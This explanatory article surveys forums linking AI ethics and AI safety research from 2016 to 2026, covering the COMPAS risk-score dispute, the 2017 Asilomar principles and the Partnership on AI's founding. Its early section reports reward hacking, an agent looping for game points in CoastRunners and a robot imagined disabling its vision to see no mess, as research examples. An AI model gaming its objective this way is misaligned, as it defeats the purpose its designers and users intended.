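# Forums that brought AI ethics and AI safety researchers together, 2016 to 2026

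## The two research communities and the forums they shared

Since about 2016, several organisations, conferences and workshops have tried to bring together two groups of researchers who study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. One group works on AI ethics, which covers the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. The other works on AI safety, which covers how to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, reliable, under human control and free of catastrophic effects. They share some subjects, but they formed around different problems, published in different places and got much of their funding from different donors. A mixed forum is an organisation, conference or workshop that was meant to include both groups, or whose subject concerned both.

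FATE, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, is a common name for the technical and social research within AI ethics. "AI safety" is harder to define. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the way safety researchers and organisations talk about their field conflicts with a simple and appealing definition, on which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition would make most AI ethics a branch of AI safety, leaving no gap for a forum to close. The narrower definition above follows the field's own usage. The two communities it describes are loose, and many people have worked in both.

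### A risk score with unequal errors

In the early 2010s, people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, received a computer-generated score predicting whether they would commit another crime. The program, COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, computed the scores from 137 questions, none about race. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that the program erred about equally often for Black and white defendants, but more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. It had labelled as higher risk 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not, and as lower risk 47.7% of white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28.0% of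 Black defendants who did.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, and other analysts pointed out that the scores were well calibrated: a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that critics and defenders were measuring different things. They set out three conditions that a fair score might meet:

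- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a probability of, say, 60%, about 60% do reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A method can approximately meet all three only when one of those exceptions approximately holds.

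Suppose a tool rates each person's chance of reoffending as either 60% or 20%, and both scores are accurate in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 60 people get the high score, and 24 of them never reoffend; of the 40 with the low score, 32 never reoffend. In group B, only 20 people get the high score, and 8 of them never reoffend; of the 80 with the low score, 64 never reoffend. A score of 60% means the same thing in each group, but among people who never reoffend, 24 of 56 in group A (43%) got the high score, compared with 8 of 72 in group B (11%). Someone has to decide whether equally accurate scores or equal error rates matter more, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend an answer.

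COMPAS scores had already influenced sentencing. After seeing the scores of a man convicted of stealing a lawnmower, a Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

### An agent that earned its reward the wrong way

Safety researchers had a more comic example that year. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking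 over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. One was reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies its objective as written but defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. It might also knock over a vase to finish faster (a harmful side effect) or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting (unsafe exploration). The other two problems were how to supervise a system when frequent human checks are impractical and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training. The paper treated all five as accidents, meaning unintended harm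 from poor design, and avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which the researchers thought invited loose speculation. They strongly supported work on fairness and privacy but wrote that they were discussing "another class of problem".

It is open to argument how separate the classes are. In both examples, a measurable stand-in replaced what people cared about. New criminal charges stood in for crime, and game points stood in for winning a race. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue that the two communities diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that carry old inequities into new systems. Safety researchers therefore favor better training and oversight methods, while ethics researchers favor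 regulation, legal responsibility and a say for affected people. The communities also differ over timing. The boat harmed nobody, but it was of interest because of what the same fault might do in a more powerful system. Many ethics researchers object that attention to such future risks takes money and talent from work on harms that people already suffer. The safety side's complaint, also in Roytburg and Miller, is that demands for justice or inclusion are often too general for an engineer to act on.

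### Where they published and who paid

Fairness researchers got their own venue in 2014, when the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) first met at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference then abbreviated NIPS. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, included questions about which formal fairness properties would be meaningful and how to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy. On the day of the third workshop, in November 2016, a preprint appeared that purported to infer criminality from photographs of faces, and the blog Nuit Blanche (2016) recorded demands for its removal. The workshops grew into a full conference, FAT*, in February 2018. Its organisers expected more than 450 people and had accepted 17 papers, and the programme covered law and the social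 sciences as well as computer science (FAT*, 2018). The conference is now called FAccT.

Safety researchers had nothing comparable, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. In 2016 the field relied on workshops inside larger conferences. One of them, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS, presented 29 safety papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it and described such workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give it a place to publish. Much other safety work has appeared as preprints, company research or posts on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. This difference in publishing matters for mixed forums because an academic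 conference publication counts toward an ethics researcher's career but may be of little use to a safety researcher at a company or nonprofit.

The largest early sums for AI safety came from a few donors worried about advanced AI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000. The grants also paid for 15 workshops by the end of 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart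 Russell. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field.

Technology companies and foundations interested in civil society funded ethics research. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists the fund's first $7.6 million in grants, most of which went to centres at Harvard and MIT, with smaller grants to FAT/ML and the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society. The 2018 FAT* conference received money from the same initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, contributions now go into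 one pool, and sponsors have no say over papers or speakers.

In 2016 and 2017 neither community was clearly worse funded than the other, and their funding overlapped. The Future of Life Institute's grants included a project on making AI systems explain their decisions and another on economic effects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge received money from the ethics fund, and the call for papers by Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) also lists it as a sponsor of the NIPS safety workshop. Safety funding has since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The nearest available figure for ethics covers only one conference. MacArthur Foundation's *Association for Computing Machinery* lists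 $150,000 for FAccT over three years from 2026.

### Three kinds of forum

Mixed forums differ in how long they last and in how people get into the room.

A standing membership body has staff, a budget and usually a board. One multistakeholder example is the Partnership on AI, which companies founded in 2016 and which later admitted universities and civil society groups. Such a body can work on a disagreement for years, but its members can leave, and whoever controls its board or funding can redirect it.

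A one-off workshop that produces a report brings invited people together for one or more days. A smaller group then drafts the report, often over many months, and circulates it for comment. The convener's invitation list largely determines the mix of ethics and safety researchers. The author list may be narrower or broader than the attendee list, so both are worth checking.

Organizers of a recurring academic meeting choose its content through a call for papers and peer review, and participants don't have to agree with each other. The meeting's balance depends on who submits, who reviews and which subjects the call lists, and it can shift from year to year without anyone deciding to change it. These forms can combine, as when a membership association runs an annual conference.

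### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Two communities may share a building and still interact little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement using two scales. The first, engagement, is how directly people address the other field's positions. The second, integration, is how far they bring the two fields' concerns into one framework.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What people do |
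|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Try to discredit the other side |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Decline to address the other side's arguments |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Share a venue, pursue separate agendas and avoid their disagreements |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Map disagreements openly and work jointly on shared problems |

The "high" rating for coexistence means that both sets of concerns are present, without any serious argument between the people who hold them.

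Each mode has its uses. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and who gets to define a "serious" problem, though it easily turns into attacks on people's motives. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work, and it is the most common mode, at about 95% of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified. Coexistence helps a broad coalition present a united position to regulators, but problems that belong to both fields go unexamined and each field reinvents the other's tools. Bridging takes more effort and is not always desirable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a forced synthesis could dilute two useful lines of inquiry.

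Coexistence and bridging are easy to confuse from the outside because both put safety and ethics on the same programme. For example, a conference might consider a learning system that advises judges on whom to release before trial, and that earns reward when few of the people released are arrested again. Under compartmentalised coexistence, fairness researchers would compare error rates by race in one room while safety researchers discussed faulty rewards in another. A speaker from each side would state their priorities on a closing panel, and the proceedings would have separate chapters on fairness and on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend. But the system could earn nearly perfect reward by advising release for almost nobody, and the people left in jail would come disproportionately from the group with higher risk scores. The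 faulty reward and the disparity are parts of the same problem, which the two groups would not have discussed together.

Under critical bridging, a mixed team at the same conference would start with the system, work out how the reward and the racial disparity interact, and write one test that covers both. A structured debate would cover the questions the team could not settle, such as whether courts should use the system at all, or whether safety researchers should spend their time on systems this limited. The published report would include the remaining disagreements.

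### What to ask of each forum

The same questions apply to every forum, because readers can learn little about what happened there from a programme or a list of famous names. Who convened the forum, and who paid for it? Who attended, and from which community? Did the participants reach agreement by vote, by consensus, by peer review, or by having a few authors draft a text for others to sign? What did the forum produce, and did any company, government or later researcher use it? Did the mix of people and subjects change?

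A forum's name is poor evidence of what its participants discussed. In February 2016, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosted a workshop called "AI, Ethics, and Safety". *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016) reported that the most contested talk was Toby Walsh's, on why the technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, may never happen. That dispute was about future systems, even though the workshop's title named both ethics and safety.

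Drift is a change over time in a forum's participants or subjects toward one community. Showing it takes evidence from at least two dates. A conference that drew nine safety researchers for every ethics researcher in both its first and fifth years was one-sided from the start but has not drifted. A workshop that met only once cannot drift. The likely causes of one-sidedness from the start are the convener, the funder, the invitation list and how the organisers defined the subject, whereas if a forum drifted, something must have changed after it opened, such as its membership, its funding or the research people submitted.

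## The 2017 Asilomar conference and its 23 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, executives, economists, philosophers and lawyers to the Asilomar conference grounds in California and asked them to agree on principles for the development of AI. They agreed on 23, on subjects including privacy, weapons and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Thousands of people have since signed the principles. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the text, although ProPublica had published its analysis of COMPAS the year before.

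### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The Institute dates from 2014 and has campaigned on nuclear weapons as well as AI. Its president in 2017 was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of CSER, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a safety researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

The Future of Life Institute held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from Tallinn and CSER. According to the Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and promised that nobody would share a speaker's remarks without permission, so that AI developers could talk candidly with each other and with experts in economics, law and ethics. The 11-member scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google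 and Microsoft. Participants discussed the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves. In a session on law and ethics, they considered liability for self-driving cars and rules for military and financial systems, but the session's published questions did not include discrimination.

An open letter and a grant programme followed. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey drafted the letter and a list of research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group studying threats to humanity's future, where Dewey then worked. The letter has more than 11,000 signatures. Elon Musk, who had attended, pledged $10 million, which paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants to 37 research teams.

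Tegmark came to think the letter was too weak. In the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), he wrote that it "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. With safety research now established, the Institute was turning to what he called the most controversial and most important topic, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. Looking back after a year, he described Asilomar, which he had convened, as "a milestone in mainstreaming AGI safety". He valued the conference because prominent AI researchers had put their names to concerns about very advanced AI.

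### Five days at Asilomar

A workshop for the 37 grant recipients came first, on 4 and 5 January. The programme, published in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), grouped their talks under value learning, verification and safe self-modification, control and uncertainty, governance and ethics, and education. The governance and ethics speakers included Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, who both worked on autonomous weapons, and Wendell Wallach, who had written about teaching machines morality. One panel discussed what could go wrong with AGI, and another discussed how fast a self-improving system might advance.

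Value learning was a response to the kind of failure the boat-racing agent had shown. Programmers let the system infer what people want instead of writing down a reward. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, a set of slides by Krakovna (2017), summarises several approaches. Russell proposed that a person demonstrate the right actions to the machine. Owain Evans pointed out that people act inconsistently and often fail to get what they want, so a machine that assumed their behaviour reflected their goals would learn the wrong ones. He wanted the method to correct for human biases, meaning biases in an individual's decisions rather than a system's unequal treatment of groups.

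The main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January, with five half-day sessions of talks and panels. The first session mixed AI, economics and law. The next three covered the economy, how to create human-level AI, and superintelligence, and the last covered law, policy and ethics. Most of the people closest to AI ethics spoke in the last session. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research sat on its law panel with a lawyer, a law professor, Google's general counsel and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthony Romero, director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sat on its policy panel. Neither gave a separate talk.

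The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, an MIT research centre on brains and machines, and the investor Alexander Tamas, who had paid for an AI safety fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute. All seven members of the scientific committee had also served on the committee for the Puerto Rico conference, and none of them worked mainly on fairness.

The Institute counted 146 attendees. Its booklet of biographies, the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), has 149 entries and omits a few people who came, such as Google's co-founder Larry Page. Sorting the entries by the posts and subjects they list gives these numbers:

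| Background | Biographies |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 18 |
| OpenAI, including a co-founder and one researcher about to join | 7 |
| Other technology companies (such as IBM, Facebook, Apple, Baidu and Tesla) | 14 |
| Existential-risk organisations | 27 |
| Ethics or law of robots and AI, as main subject | 7 |
| Civil liberties and human rights groups | 2 |
| Fairness research | 1 |

Four people appear in two rows. Most of the remaining 77 were university researchers, many of them in computer science. The 27 people from existential-risk organisations held posts at or had co-founded the Future of Humanity Institute (10), the Future of Life Institute itself (9), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (5) or CSER (3).

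Crawford is the only fairness researcher, and only her entry lists data discrimination and algorithmic accountability. A generous count would add Meredith Whittaker of Google, who advised governments on data ethics and privacy, and perhaps Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who listed ethics and social policy among many interests. The two people from rights groups were Romero, who led a civil liberties organisation, and Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. The ethics represented at Asilomar was therefore mainly moral philosophy, robot law and opposition to autonomous weapons. Almost none of the researchers who measured how deployed systems treated different groups of people attended.

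### From a long list to 23 principles

The organisers began drafting months before anyone arrived. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps, simplified, and reduced the list to a set of principles.
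3. They surveyed the attendees before the conference, asking for improvements and additional principles, and revised the set heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised set. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers polled all the attendees on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

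Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology who attended, valued the first two steps most. Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had already published their own principles or reports. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compared the Institute's work to a "meta-analysis" of those proposals and gave that as his reason for signing.

The Institute's account includes no earlier wordings and no poll results for individual principles, so nobody can trace a principle from draft to final text. One principle can, however, be compared with the conference programme. The session on law, policy and ethics included the question of how to update "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms to be more fair, ethical and efficient". The second principle, on research funding, includes a similar question about how to "update our legal systems to be more fair and efficient",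 but does not mention making algorithms fairer. Two other questions in that principle, about robust systems and automation, also closely match questions in the programme, so the wordings probably have a common origin. It is not known which came first or why they differ.

### What a 90% rule lets through

If all 146 attendees answered the final poll, a principle needed 132 supporters, and any 15 people could defeat it. Google and DeepMind had enough people there to do so, as did the existential-risk organisations. The ten people in the last three rows of the table were too few, even voting together. There is no evidence that anyone voted as a bloc, but the drafters had to take the larger groups' objections seriously.

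Such a rule favours wording that people can accept for different reasons, and proposals that would burden someone in the room are the most likely to fail. Suppose one breakout group had proposed that courts should not use a risk score whose errors fall more heavily on one race, and another that courts should be able to get an explanation of any score. If 80% of attendees had supported the first and 95% the second, only the second would have survived, even if the first group's supporters cared far more about theirs, because the poll measured only how many people agreed.

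The rule also made the principles harder to dismiss as the opinion of one faction, because they needed support from 90% of a group that included Yann LeCun of Facebook, a sceptic about existential risk. A majority vote could have produced a sharper list that half the field ignored.

Researchers who signed the same principle could still disagree about what it implied. The Capability Caution principle reads: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI may be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Institute that, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, but that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought that idea distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy,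 a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, supported the principle, arguing that AI researchers should prepare for maximally capable AI, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Both men signed the document, which does not record their disagreement, an example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence.

### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the 23 into three groups.

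The five principles under "Research Issues" set the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". They call for funding for work on beneficial uses, for exchange between researchers and policymakers, and for a culture of trust and transparency. They also call for developers to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards".

"Ethics and Values" is the largest group, with 13 principles. It starts with safety and the ability to find out why a system caused harm. It makes designers responsible for the moral implications of their systems and calls for highly autonomous systems to have goals that "align with human values". Two principles concern privacy and personal data, and two concern spreading AI's benefits and prosperity to as many people as possible. Others address human control, the health of civic life and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

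The five "Longer-term Issues" include Capability Caution. Under two others, planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" should be in proportion to their expected impact, and systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The last is that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and all humanity.

The word "fair" occurs once, in the question about legal systems, and "race" occurs only in the sense of a competition. Several principles relate to the concerns of fairness researchers but don't address them directly. Under the Human Values principle, for instance, AI should be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". A reader could take this to rule out discrimination, but it gives developers nothing to measure.

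The Judicial Transparency principle comes closest to addressing fairness. It calls for an autonomous system involved in a court's decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A tool like COMPAS could fully meet that standard, with its maker explaining every score to an auditor, and still have the unequal error rates that ProPublica found. The principle would help someone discover the disparity, but it doesn't address whether the disparity is acceptable.

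The two principles on sharing benefits have a different limitation. Lin told Conn that aiming to benefit as many people as possible assumes consequentialism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall results. On that view, severe harm to a small group can be justified if enough other people gain. Lin thought this reasoning came naturally to engineers and worried that they would use it without knowing its limits. Fairness research is largely about such cases, where a system works well on average but badly for some people.

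It is impossible to tell whether a principle on discrimination failed the poll or whether nobody proposed one. Later drafters usually included the subject. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines and found justice or fairness in 68.

### Critics and the organisers' answer

The most common objection was that nobody had to follow the principles. Gizmodo reported soon after the conference that they had no provision for enforcement or updating, and that developers could violate them without consequences. Lin replied that norms can work without legal penalties. The United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, he said, but mostly abided by it to avoid global condemnation. He was less hopeful by April, when he told Conn that norms were "much better than nothing" but a poor main safeguard. He also said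 that a code of ethics would be harder to impose on AI developers than on doctors and lawyers, who need training and a licence, because anyone who can write code can work on AI.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, objected to the principles' vagueness. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he discussed the principle that AI should respect the processes on which a healthy society depends. People disagree about what a healthy society is, so someone has to choose an interpretation. Hibbard argued that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to choose well.

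The narrowness of the group made that harder to accept. The organisers had chosen the place where biologists met in 1975 to agree on guidelines for genetic engineering. Stilgoe, who studies science policy, has pointed out that the researchers who would have to follow those guidelines also set that meeting's agenda. Much the same was true in 2017, when about a quarter of the biographies belonged to people at technology companies. In *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), the executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) said that its staff and advisers had "helped develop and agree" the principles.

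The organisers described the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and never presented them as rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Institute, told Gizmodo that he wanted people to interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, so long as developers thought about the effects of their tools. He also said the Institute hoped to involve a very diverse set of participants while grounding the process in the knowledge of those who build AI.

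That is a fair answer on enforcement, since a discussion document does not need penalties, but a weaker one on participation. Developers' expertise is a good reason to invite them, but it does not explain why the conference had 27 people from existential-risk organisations and one fairness researcher. Lin told Gizmodo that there was much talk at Asilomar of aligning AI with human values, "but little discussion of what these human values are". Researchers who had studied whom existing systems harmed could have made that discussion more concrete.

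In the annual report, Tegmark claimed that the principles "had real teeth", meaning that they explicitly mention superintelligence, self-improving AI and existential risk, and that leading researchers signed them anyway. By that measure the conference succeeded. The report gives figures for signatures and press coverage but does not name any company that changed its practices.

### Signatures, a resolution and later letters

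Most signatories were not AI researchers. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signatures early on, 880 of them (about 38%) from AI and robotics researchers. The total later reached 5,720, which the Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers (31%) and 3,923 others, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and the ACLU's Romero. The figures do not show how many signatories worked on fairness.

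California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 and again in 2023. The second resolution, ACR 96, reproduces the principles and supports them as guiding values for AI development and policy. As a concurrent resolution, it states the legislature's opinion and places no legal duty on developers. The text is on LegiScan, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, records the resolution's enactment in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

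The Institute moved further toward AGI. In December 2017 it opened a second grant competition, restricted to AGI safety. The next conference in the series, in Puerto Rico in January 2019, was called Beneficial AGI. The change of grant topic is good evidence that the Institute's funding shifted toward AGI. The evidence that its conferences also shifted is weaker, because a title does not show who attended, and the 2015 and 2017 programmes had already given similar space to human-level AI and superintelligence.

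The Future of Life Institute's public campaigns were broader. *FLI Open Letters* lists a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, with 31,810 signatures. In October 2023 the Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published a letter with the phrase "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats" in its title. They asked for three specific US policies, a more definite demand than anything in the 23 principles.

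By October 2025 the Institute had taken a stricter position on superintelligence than the last Asilomar principle, which had set conditions on developing it. Its new statement, which has more than 106,000 signatures, called for a ban on development until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. In March 2026 the Institute announced work with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companion apps, including a form for reporting it.

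Another group has since used the Asilomar name. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. Based on their discussions, the conference's secretariat adopted the principles set out in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) and left them open to revision.

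## The Partnership on AI: founders, members and control

On 28 September 2016, a little over three months before the Asilomar conference, five technology companies announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, now usually called the Partnership on AI. The founders were Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, together with DeepMind, and they meant the organisation to last. It took up bias in data and in the systems built from it, a subject that the Asilomar principles left out. Existential-risk institutes and civil liberties groups joined, and critics have argued ever since over how much influence the companies kept.

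### The founders and the board

In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) described a non-profit forum that would develop best practices on difficult ethical questions and help people in other fields assess the companies' work. The companies sent researchers to run it, including Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. Vanian (2017), reporting for Fortune in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, pointed out that these rivals also had a self-interested motive, since they stood to gain from countering negative public attitudes to AI.

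Apple had worked with the Partnership since before its launch and formally joined as a founding member on 27 January 2017, which is why the Partnership's pages sometimes count five founders and sometimes six. On the same day, the Partnership named a board of twelve. According to its statement, available in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), all twelve members had equal votes.

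| Company directors | Outside directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado (Google and DeepMind) | Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Tom Gruber (Apple) | Jason Furman (Peterson Institute for International Economics) |
| Ralf Herbrich (Amazon) | Subbarao Kambhampati (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Yann LeCun (Facebook) | Carol Rose (ACLU) |
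| Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |

According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, and Google and DeepMind share one seat.

The two sides had equal numbers but were not equally independent of each other, because the companies chose the outside directors. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* reports that the existing board selected them for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research. That board consisted of company researchers. Members could also change sides. OpenAI counted as a nonprofit in 2017, but by January 2020 the Partnership listed it among its for-profit members.

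Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was the only outside director who worked mainly on safety. Rose, who ran the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, told Nextgov that she hoped to put human rights and civil liberties on data scientists' agenda, because their choices were "deeply political". She said she would leave if the Partnership turned out to be toothless.

### Who joined in 2017

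In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 new members, eight of them companies. The 14 nonprofits included the Future of Humanity Institute, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil liberties group), Data & Society, and Upturn, which works on technology and civil rights. In October the Partnership added 21 more members, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Life Institute, AI Now and Amnesty International. It also appointed its first executive director, Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House.

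That brought the partnership to 53 members, of which 19 were companies (counting Google and DeepMind separately) and 34 were nonprofits or academic groups. Three of the 34 existed mainly to study or reduce risks from advanced AI: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did some of the same work. At least ten others worked mainly on rights, privacy or the social effects of technology, so ethics groups outnumbered safety groups from the first year, the reverse of the balance at Asilomar.

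Both the AI safety and AI ethics communities had reasons to join the Partnership. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, welcomed a forum in which "technology leaders can share best practices". Data & Society (2017) thought that AI had attracted too much "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety", and that research on how people live with the technology could clarify the debate.

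The directors invited three guests, none of them safety researchers, to their meeting in Chicago that spring. Julia Angwin had worked on ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Sendhil Mullainathan had co-written the proof about conflicting standards for a fair risk score. James Manyika of McKinsey led research on the economy.

### Pillars and working groups

The Partnership organised its plans under seven "thematic pillars". The Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes six of them:

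- **Safety-critical AI:** systems in settings such as healthcare and transport, where an error can kill.
- **Fair, transparent and accountable AI:** hidden biases in data, and systems that can explain their conclusions.
- **AI, labor and the economy:** lost and changed jobs, and how widely people share the gains.
- **Collaborations between people and AI systems:** for instance, tools that help doctors to diagnose or drivers to avoid a crash.
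- **Social and societal influences:** effects on privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights.
- **AI and social good:** uses in education, housing, public health and sustainability.

The seventh was a catch-all for special initiatives, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *22 companies join Partnership on AI*.

Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* noted that several of the Partnership's pillars closely resembled the Asilomar principles. The resemblance is clear on safety, transparency and shared prosperity, but not on fairness. The safety pillar concerned cars and hospitals, which made it more practical than Asilomar's longer-term principles. But it also asked for systems "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and the Partnership's general goals mentioned "containment", a term safety researchers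 use for keeping a system within set limits.

Three working groups started in April and May 2018, and more than 150 people soon took part in them. The Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* lists two chairs for each group, one from a company and one from outside industry. Elonnai Hickok of India's Centre for Internet and Society and Michael Chui of McKinsey led the group on labour and the economy. Edward Felten of Princeton and Verity Harding of DeepMind led the one on fair, transparent and accountable AI. Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, led the Safety-Critical AI group, which later produced work on safe learning and on publication norms.

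### Who paid, and what members owed

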